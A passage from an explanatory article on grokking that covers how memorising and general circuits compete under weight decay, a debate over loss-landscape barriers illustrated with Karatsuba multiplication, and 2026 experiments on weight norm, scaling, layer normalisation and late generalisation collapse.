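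The experiments broadly agree with this picture. In a typical run without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking, and the excluded loss never rose, so the general circuit apparently did not form. With a modulus of 53, the network had only about 840 training pairs to memorise. It never generalised at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suspect that memorising so few pairs incurs only a small weight-decay penalty, which would put C only slightly above 1.

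Varma and colleagues tested this competition most directly in 2023. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they explained grokking by the two circuits' different efficiencies under weight decay, and correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", a network trained near the critical dataset size generalises late and only partially. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) similarly links the delay before generalisation to the gap in weight size between the two solutions. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked, while on sparse parity the networks generalised as soon as they memorised.

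### The Karatsuba objection

These results bear on an older dispute about whether gradient descent can replace one working algorithm with another. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because they help on more training examples and so are reinforced more. The extended uv model works the same way, since every training pair contributes gradient to the general circuit, while a memorised answer gets gradient only from its own pair.

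One commenter objected that the old circuit has to go first, and that removing it lowers accuracy. The commenter compared this to metal grains, which can fail to merge into one crystal, even over geological time, because the energy barrier is too high. The commenter also gave an example from chip design, where one kind of multiplier adds up shifted copies of a number in a cascade of adders. Karatsuba's method instead combines intermediate results so that it uses one fewer multiplication. For 23 × 45, it computes 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45, then subtracts the first two from the third to get 22. The answer is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. The 45 is useless until the subtraction is in place. The commenter could not see how small changes could turn the first multiplier into the second without an intermediate stage that performs worse than either.

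Another commenter replied that a network with many parameters will nearly always have some direction that weakens the old circuit and strengthens the new one without raising the loss. A large enough network could run both multipliers side by side and output a weighted average of their results, and the weighting could shift gradually from one to the other without changing the answer.

Extra parameters can give a network a way around a barrier between two solutions. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − x²)², with the old solution at x = −1 and the new one at x = 1. Any path between them passes through x = 0, where the loss is ½. Adding a second weight y changes the loss to ½(1 − x² − y²)². Both solutions then lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, where the loss is zero, and the network can follow the circle from one to the other.

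The objector replied that training makes parameters depend on one another, so counting them as if they were independent is misleading. In a memory chip with millions of connections, changing any single connection makes the chip worse, even if replacing a whole column with a new row would improve it. The local minimum at zero that weight decay creates in deep linear networks supports this point, since it exists at any width. The objector also argued that averaging two finished multipliers requires the new one to exist already. Removing the old one is then pruning, which doesn't explain how the new one formed. The other commenter agreed that two multiplication algorithms were unlikely to develop side by side spontaneously.

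In modular addition, the evidence supports the reply. The general circuit was not yet working when memorisation ended, and it developed while the memorised solution kept the training loss low. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the training loss fell steadily throughout the transition. The term "pruning" fits only the cleanup phase. However, the circuit grew from traces that were already there. Nanda pointed out that the starting embedding, when projected onto the main directions of the finished one, already looked roughly circular.

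But modular addition is an unusually easy case for blending. The network adds up the scores from its components, so a memorised answer and a calculated one, each at half strength, make a full-strength answer. Even a faint wave circuit slightly favours the correct answer, whereas a half-built Karatsuba multiplier outputs a wrong number. Blending is harder when both solutions need the same component for different jobs. An attention head, for example, can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. Even if a level path connects the two solutions, something may have to push the weights along it, as on the circle in the example above, where the gradient is zero everywhere. In modular addition, weight decay does this because the new solution has smaller weights overall.

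Other work is closer to the objector's view. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that once training has found a reasonable solution, refining it is easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that gets stuck after learning one of two patterns. Noise eventually carries it over a barrier, and the training and test errors both fall abruptly. This is a real local barrier, but the network never memorises, and the training error stays flat until the escape. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

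### Speeding up, delaying and undoing the switch

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how the size of the weights affects the grokking delay. They trained a network without attention on addition modulo 59 and recorded the overall size of its weights when it grokked. In new runs, after memorisation, they rescaled the weights at every step to hold them at a fixed multiple of that size. At 0.85 times that size, the median run generalised after 1,492 steps. At 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 times, it took 4,077, 13,426 and 27,925 steps.

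Longer training showed that large weights only delay grokking. Truong and colleagues had at first concluded that they prevent it, because none of the runs with weights at 1.30 times the usual size generalised within 20,000 steps. In an attention network without layer normalisation (a step that rescales vectors inside the network to a standard size), the median delay rose from 718 steps with weights at 0.85 times the usual size to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times.

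The delay in the first network grew exponentially with the size of the weights, up to about 1.25 times the usual size. Truong and colleagues did not derive this law from theory. One possible reason is that larger weights give the memorised answers higher scores, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the correct answer's score rises. The experiment also shows that the general circuit can replace the memorising one without the weights shrinking overall. Even when the total size of the weights is fixed, a circuit that produces a higher score from the same amount of weight has an advantage.

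*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) compared 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers. According to its fitted law, grokking becomes about 4 times faster when the training data is doubled, about 1.6 times faster when the weight decay is, and only about 1.2 times faster when the width is. The strong effect of data makes sense if each extra training pair makes memorising harder but not calculating. The weak effect of width suggests that lucky initial weights matter little for the timing. The law explains 73% of the variation, so it is only a rough guide.

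Weight decay helps only within limits, and too much of it removes both the memorised solution and the general one. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the wave structure forms. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* includes 7,560 runs with different learning rates and weight decays. In its examples, which also differed somewhat in learning rate, a network with a decay of 0.00003 only memorised, one with 0.0001 grokked, and one with 0.001 learned the training pairs and then lost them.

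The architecture also affects the competition. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, moved layer normalisation to different places in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. Grokking was fastest when they normalised the inputs to the layer after attention. They found that a network without this normalisation uses the size of those inputs to memorise, so normalising them probably makes training less likely to favour memorising. When they normalised only the vectors that determine where each head attends, the network did not generalise within 10,000 steps. This run was much shorter than the longest delays Truong and colleagues observed, so it does not show that a real barrier prevented generalisation.

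Weight decay cannot be the only source of the signal. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, saw grokking without weight decay in a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, even though its weights kept growing. When they continued training for up to 10 million steps, test accuracy eventually collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. The same happened in a transformer trained on modular addition. Adding weight decay made the collapse much smaller in the digit network. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, the training loss does little to keep the network at a general solution.
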